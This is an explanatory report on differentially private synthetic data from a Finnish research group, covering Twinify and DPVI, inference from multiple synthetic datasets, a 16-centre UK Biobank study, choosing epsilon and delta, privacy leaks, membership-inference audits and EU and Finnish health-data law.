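Small groups are a problem even when the right counts are present. The algorithm adds equally large noise to every count, so a count of 20 is far less reliable than a count of 20,000. In the Adult experiment, some synthetic datasets contained no high-income people of a particular race. The regression then gave an enormous variance for that race's coefficient, and one such dataset was enough to make the combined interval useless. The group fixed this with a very slight penalty on large coefficients, and found that discarding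 the extreme estimates worked about as well. Neither fix affects privacy, but analysts need to know to use one of them.

### Bayesian analysis and prediction

Rubin's rules produce conventional confidence intervals, but a Bayesian analyst wants a posterior distribution for the quantity of interest. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela proved in *On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* (2023) that the analyst can compute a posterior from each synthetic dataset and mix them in equal shares. As the datasets grow in size and number, the mixture approaches the posterior that the analyst would get directly from the noisy counts.

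The synthetic datasets have to be larger than the original because mixing the posteriors does not subtract the extra sampling error. In the paper's simplest example, estimating the mean of a normal distribution, the variance of the mixture is about 1 + 2/c times the correct value, where c is the size of a synthetic dataset relative to the original. The variance is therefore about three times the correct value when the sizes are equal, and about 10% too large when c = 20. More datasets are needed too, because large datasets give narrow posteriors, and a few narrow peaks cannot add up to a smooth, wide distribution.

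The theorem also requires the data holder's and the analyst's models to be what statisticians call congenial, meaning that both lead to the same conclusions about the quantity of interest when given the same data. Suppose both parties estimate the variance of blood pressure, but the data holder's model fixes the mean at 120 and the analyst's fixes it at 125. The analyst's estimate will end up (125 − 120)² = 25 above the data holder's, however many synthetic records there are. A mismatch does less harm when the analyst estimates a mean but assumes the wrong variance, because the mixture still approaches the data holder's posterior.

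The group tested the method on the Adult regression with 100 synthetic datasets, each ten times the size of the original. For comparison, they fitted the same regression to the real data with DPVI. DPVI's coefficients were roughly right, but its intervals were far too narrow and did not narrow further as ε increased. The mixture's coverage was much better, though still imperfect because the counts omitted some information. Its intervals for the two smallest racial groups were very wide, which accurately reflects how little information the data contain about them.

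Analysts who only want predictions can use fewer datasets, training one model on each and averaging the predictions. Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, showed that m datasets give a fraction 1 − 1/m of the possible reduction in squared error, so ten give 90% of it. Averaging cannot remove the error from the privacy noise, because all the datasets come from the same noisy summary.

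### Noise-aware inference for numerical data

DPVI is the alternative to dividing numerical columns into ranges. It can also generate many datasets, but they will differ too little from one another because DPVI treats its final estimate as the true optimum. *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Variational Inference* (Alrawajfeh, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024) proposes a correction.

Their method uses all of DPVI's steps instead of only the last one. Each step produces a guess φₜ and a noisy gradient. Close to the best value φ*, the true gradient is approximately a linear function, A(φₜ − φ*). The method fits this function to the noisy gradients to estimate φ*, the point where the function is zero, and how uncertain that estimate is. It then adds this uncertainty to the ordinary uncertainty of the model. This causes no further privacy loss, because DPVI's guarantee already covers all the intermediate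 steps.

The group reports accurate coverage for linear regression with many variables and well-calibrated probabilities for logistic regression on the Adult dataset. These models are simpler than the mixture models that Twinify fits automatically. The derivation assumes that clipping does not change the gradients and that the linear approximation holds. Twinify's last update came before the paper, so its users still get the original DPVI.

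For a single planned analysis, the data holder can build the correction into the calculation. *Differentially Private Linear Regression and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) does this for linear regression and finds that intervals are too narrow without the correction.

### Combining synthetic data from 16 centres

A hospital with few patients may gain more from other hospitals' synthetic data than from its own. Prediger, Jälkö and colleagues, including Honkela and Kaski, tested this in *Collaborative learning from distributed data with differentially private synthetic data* (2024), using data on 58,253 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The data came from 16 assessment centres, which they treated as separate organisations that could not share real records. Each centre's task was to learn how ethnicity and socioeconomic factors were related to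 testing positive for the COVID-19 virus.

For most experiments, the group kept only 10% of each centre's data, leaving a few hundred records per centre. Every centre generated 100 synthetic datasets with DPVI at ε = 1. Each then combined its own real records with the others' synthetic ones, ran a Poisson regression, and applied Rubin's rules. The group measured how well the result predicted infections in real test records from all the centres.

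Thirteen of the 16 centres got better predictions when they added other centres' synthetic data to their own. Most of the improvement came from the first few contributors, and adding more than about five helped little. The exceptions were Nottingham, Croydon and Leeds, whose own data already represented the whole population well. Leeds improved with synthetic data from one or two other centres and then got worse as more was added. At ε = 2, all 16 centres benefited.

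Sharing also helped a centre whose patients differed from the wider population. In Newcastle, 96.5% of the records were of White British people, compared with 88.3% in the full data. Even when Newcastle used all its records, its own regression predicted poorly for the wider population, and adding synthetic data improved the predictions. Leaving ethnicity out of the local regression gave slightly better predictions still, but then Newcastle could learn nothing about the effect of ethnicity.

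The conditions were favourable because the centres' generating model included the same Poisson regression that the analyst would run, which made the two models compatible by design. An analyst with a different question might gain less. The study also measured predictions rather than interval coverage, and Rubin's rules cannot fully correct the intervals when DPVI ignores the privacy noise.

In practice, a centre would also struggle to find out whether it resembled Newcastle or Leeds. It could set aside some of its own records for testing, but if its patients are unusual, the test records will be unusual too. Prediger and colleagues suggest that centres could set up a joint test on data from the whole population, using cryptography and differential privacy to protect the records, but they leave this for future work.

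## Judging whether the synthetic data are anonymous, and what they may be used for

"At its best, synthetic data can be completely anonymous," Honkela told the University of Helsinki in an undated article that cites the group's 2023 conference paper on NAPSU-MQ. Honkela explained that the proof of anonymity comes from differential privacy, and that stricter anonymity makes the results less accurate. Because some information is always lost, Honkela recommended synthetic data for teaching, software development and preliminary analyses. Researchers who need a more accurate result should repeat the analysis on the real data if they can.

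Honkela gave similar advice in an interview for the LUMI AI Factory, a European service that helps organisations use AI. The interviewer, eglerean, summarised it in *Data Protection Day* as using synthetic data for previews and real data for tasks where accuracy is critical.

FCAI had earlier made stronger claims in its publicity. In December 2020, it ran the headline "Twinify solves data privacy issues" and reported that conclusions from synthetic data were as reliable as those from the original data. That claim was too strong, as the diabetes results for women and the research group's later work on confidence intervals showed. In June 2021, FCAI's *Improved method for generating synthetic data solves major privacy issues in research* quoted Kaski as saying that the group could guarantee "that no individual can be recognized", which is more than differential privacy guarantees. But Kaski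 also warned in the same article that data are not necessarily safe just because they are synthetic.

Whether a particular dataset is synthetic data "at its best" depends on choices that the data holder makes before and during fitting.

### Choosing epsilon and delta

In the *Patterns* paper, Jälkö and colleagues gave two reasons for using an ε of about 1. It matched widely accepted standards, which researchers had based on how well attackers can tell in practice whether a given person's record was in the training data (membership inference). Jälkö's team also pointed out that ε describes a worst case, in which the attacker sees the whole fitted model, whereas they released only records sampled from it.

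The second reason no longer applies if the data holder shares the fitted model, which Twinify saves as a separate file. The guarantee still holds, but without the extra safety margin. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, recommend judging the anonymity of the model rather than of a single table, because many vendors now let customers query the model and generate as many tables as they like.

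The diabetes findings for women needed ε = 4, a much weaker guarantee. Honkela was the last author of *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation* (Öztürk, Afonja and colleagues, 2026), which also used ε = 4. The team called this "a relatively weak formal guarantee" and chose it to keep the data useful enough. Researchers and regulators have not agreed on a safe value. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, many real deployments use an ε between 1 and 20, so others' use of a value is weak evidence that it is safe.

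Delta (δ) should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. An algorithm that publishes the full record of one randomly chosen person exposes someone every time it runs. It still satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, because replacing one record in the data affects the output with probability 1/n. Twinify's default δ in 2020 was exactly 1/n, so data holders should choose δ themselves.

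The *Patterns* experiments used smaller values of δ, though not always much smaller. For the diabetes data, δ was 10⁻⁶, about a fifth of one divided by the number of women. For the phone data, it was 10⁻⁵, two-thirds of one divided by the number of users. An algorithm that published each phone user's record with probability 10⁻⁵ would satisfy that δ, but would have almost a 50% chance of exposing at least one person.

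DPVI does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, because the protection from Gaussian noise weakens gradually. In the simplest case, where an algorithm adds such noise once, a single number μ describes the whole guarantee. The attacker's task is at least as hard as looking at one number and deciding whether it came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The same noise satisfies many pairs of ε and δ:

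δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For example, noise that gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has a μ of about 0.27, and gives an ε of about 1.14 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Making δ ten times smaller therefore costs little. Gomez, Honkela and their co-authors recommended reporting μ for this kind of algorithm, since a single pair of ε and δ describes only one point on the curve.

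### Leaks that epsilon does not cover

The reported ε covers only the steps that the data holder included in the privacy calculation. Many generators need the smallest and largest value in each column before fitting begins, and the step of finding these values is easy to miss.

Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, tested this on measurements of 4,898 wines. They chose one wine with extreme values in two columns (289 and 440, where the next highest values were 146.5 and 366.5). They trained two differentially private generators many times, with and without that wine. When the software took each column's range directly from the data, an attacker with only summary statistics of the synthetic tables could tell almost every time whether the wine had been included.

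When the ranges came from outside the data or from a differentially private estimate, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one case. It also failed on a wine whose values lay within the range of the other wines, even at ε = 1,000. The leak therefore came mainly from the ranges, not the generators. One of the two generators was PrivBayes, which the Finnish group used in its own comparisons.

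Twinify users need to watch for the same problem. NAPSU-MQ requires them to divide numerical columns into ranges, and Jälkö and colleagues rescaled continuous features to run from 0 to 1. Both steps need a minimum and a maximum, which a data holder could set at 0 and 110 for age without looking at the records. The list of possible categories can cause the same problem. If a rare diagnosis code is on the list only because one patient has it, the code can reveal that the patient is in the data.

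A data holder who has to tune the model's settings on the real data can do so under differential privacy, though Jälkö and colleagues noted that this may take much more computing time.

Deleting synthetic rows that happen to match real ones breaks the differential privacy guarantee, because it requires another look at the real records. An attacker could notice that a common combination of values is missing and infer that a real person has it. Under differential privacy, a matching row is harmless in itself, because it could have appeared by chance even if that person's record had not been in the data.

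Jälkö and colleagues warned that rounding can make even securely generated noise fail to protect people. A computer can store only some decimal numbers, so adding noise to 44 and to 45 can give slightly different sets of possible results. If a result could have come only from 44, the attacker can rule out 45 regardless of ε. This problem can affect any differentially private software. eglerean quoted Honkela as saying that "implementing differential privacy securely is hard", though tools such as the open-source library OpenDP are making it easier.

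### Rare patients and small groups

Patients with unusual records need protection most, because a generator trained without differential privacy tends to blend common records together but may memorise distinctive ones. *Position*, the 2026 paper on privacy claims, cites studies in which attacks succeeded much more often on rare records, even when average measures of privacy looked good.

Differential privacy protects every record to the same stated level, but this makes the data less accurate for small groups. Suppose a municipality has one resident with a rare disease. If the synthetic data reliably showed whether the municipality had one case or none, they would reveal that person's diagnosis. The noise that hides this one case also distorts other small counts. Ganev and De Cristofaro cite evidence that the same effect distorted counts for small and minority communities in the US census.

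A data holder can limit the damage by merging rare categories according to a public classification, or by building outside medical knowledge into the model. Without these steps, researchers who study a rare disease will probably need the real data.

The protection for rare patients is also incomplete when δ is above zero. *Position* points out that the small probability of failure that δ allows can fall mainly on rare and minority records, which is another reason to keep δ very small.

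### Attacks and audits

Many vendors and researchers try to demonstrate privacy by measuring how close the synthetic records are to real ones. The usual tests compare the synthetic records' distances to the training records with those of a second set of real records that the generator has not seen. Ganev and De Cristofaro show that these tests can fail badly. In one example, the "synthetic" table is an exact copy of the second set of real records, and it passes every test. In another, a table with slightly altered copies of three unusual training records passes because it also contains 70 copies of an average record, which hide the three in the statistics. They report that about half of the leading vendors rely only on such tests.

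Direct attacks are more informative. Öztürk and colleagues compared 11 ways of generating synthetic gene-expression data from two groups of cancer patients, of about 1,000 and 5,000 people. They gave attackers the synthetic data and a list of real patients, and measured how well the attackers could identify the patients whose records were used to train the generator.

Two neural networks without differential privacy were the most vulnerable generators. Against them, an attack that wrongly flagged 10% of outsiders as training patients could correctly flag up to 92% of the real ones. Two differentially private generators, DP-CVAE and DP-PGM, both at ε = 4, generally kept attacks close to guessing, which would flag about 10% of the training patients. On the larger dataset, one attack on DP-PGM did better than guessing when the attacker also had a separate sample of real patients.

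This protection made the data less useful. The team trained classifiers on the synthetic data to predict cancer type, or subtype in the smaller dataset, and scored them relative to classifiers trained on real data:

| Generator | Differential privacy | Score, about 1,000 patients | Score, about 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate normal | None | 100% | 100% |
| DP-PGM | ε = 4 | 85% | 91% |
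| DP-CVAE | ε = 4 | 47% | 78% |
| CTGAN | None | 33% | 9% |

DP-PGM lost more than these scores suggest. For the smaller dataset, its synthetic data contained no strongly correlated pairs of genes, so researchers could not have used them to study how genes work together. CTGAN, a neural network without differential privacy, also did well on one of the main measures of resistance to attack, apparently because it learned so little from the data. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of privacy unless the data are also useful.

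When Öztürk and colleagues raised ε from 1 to 50 for the differentially private generators, the attacks still succeeded only slightly more often than guessing. This supports the group's 2021 argument that ordinary attackers learn much less than ε allows. But the team cautioned that averages can hide a few very exposed patients and that an attacker with access to the model might do better.

An audit tests only whether the software provides the guarantee its developers claim. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, audited two widely used generators that fit a model to noisy counts. To make one record's presence as easy to detect as they could, they used a table of ten identical records, with or without one completely different record. They trained 10,000 models, half on each version, and then trained a classifier to identify the version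 from the synthetic data and the noisy counts.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the theory allowed a μ of up to 0.45, and the audit found a μ of at least 0.43. The best possible attacker would guess correctly 58.9% of the time at the theoretical limit, and at least 58.5% of the time according to the audit. The software therefore leaked almost as much as the theory allowed, but no more. Earlier audits at ε = 1 had detected no leakage, so they could not have shown whether the noise was too small.

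The main test used a simplified version of both generators and did not cover Twinify. But since this kind of audit uses invented records, a data holder could run one on Twinify without any privacy loss. In FCAI's *AI's blabbing problem*, Antti Koskela, formerly of Honkela's group, says that auditing "checks that our math, calculations, and implementations are correct". An audit can reveal a mistake, but passing one does not prove the guarantee, which still depends on the mathematics.

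*Position* proposes that anyone who claims synthetic data are private should at least state which attacks the claim covers, which risks remain, and what the evidence is. A differential privacy guarantee with a stated ε counts as evidence. A Twinify user could meet this standard by publishing ε, δ, the definition of neighbouring datasets, and the source of the value ranges and settings.

Honkela's current project, *Practical Private Synthetic Health Data (PrivSyn)*, also aims to develop ways of checking that synthetic data have the claimed privacy properties, and to make the data more accurate under strong privacy. According to Forskning.fi, the Research Council of Finland granted the project €410,009 for 2024 to 2026. Honkela's group plans to add the resulting methods to Twinify, though the package has had no recent update.

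### What the law allows

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anonymous information is not personal data, so data protection law does not apply to it. Regulators consider whether three risks are reasonably likely, not just conceivable: that someone could single out a person, link records about them, or infer something about them. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that differential privacy can reduce all three risks enough when the data holder applies it properly, but that similarity tests cannot. They do not count general findings as a privacy violation. For example, if synthetic data show that people with diabetes have a higher risk of alcohol-related death, the finding concerns everyone with diabetes, including people whose records were never in the data.

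The health-data rules can be stricter than the GDPR. Honkela discussed this in a December 2020 written statement to the Finnish parliament's social affairs and health committee, *Lausunto Hallituksen esityksestä eduskunnalle laiksi sosiaali- ja terveydenhuollon asiakastietojen sähköisestä käsittelystä*. Companies that develop health apps with machine learning need data about individuals, but Finland's law on the secondary use of health data gave them access only to aggregated statistics. Honkela wrote that the GDPR would allow them to use anonymised synthetic data, but that the Finnish law left this unclear. As another option, Honkela suggested letting developers train models through an interface protected by differential privacy.

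In April 2025, Honkela commented on a draft amendment to the same law in *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi sosiaali- ja terveystietojen toissijaisesta käytöstä annetun lain*. Honkela supported the proposed checks on anonymisation but warned that the draft could leave the work to organisations without the skills to do it. If the organisations involved could not agree on who should combine the data, Honkela wanted Findata, the Finnish authority that grants permits for health data, to combine them. NVIDIA's earlier profile described Honkela as a privacy expert in Findata's steering group.

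Honkela also wanted to limit exceptions to the rule that researchers must work in a secure computing environment. According to the statement, both the existing Finnish law and the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a new EU regulation on sharing health data, apply this rule even to anonymised data. This may conflict with Honkela's suggestion to the University of Helsinki that registers could share anonymous synthetic data much like open data. The April statement did not discuss synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the rule would apply to them. The EHDS regulation was adopted in 2025, and most of its rules on secondary use apply from March 2029.

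In November 2025, Honkela said in FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* that the Finnish law and the EHDS also require AI systems developed with health data to be anonymous. He was discussing a study in which Marlon Tobaben and colleagues, including Jälkö and Honkela, examined image classifiers they had fine-tuned on small sensitive datasets. Larger datasets made the training data harder to identify, but removing the risk this way would require impractically large datasets. The study did not test synthetic data, but the legal requirement could matter to a data holder who wants to share a Twinify model fitted to health data, since that model is also a machine-learning system.

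Even if researchers may use synthetic records only in a secure environment, the records can save time. A researcher can write and test analysis code on them, then run the finished code on the real data.
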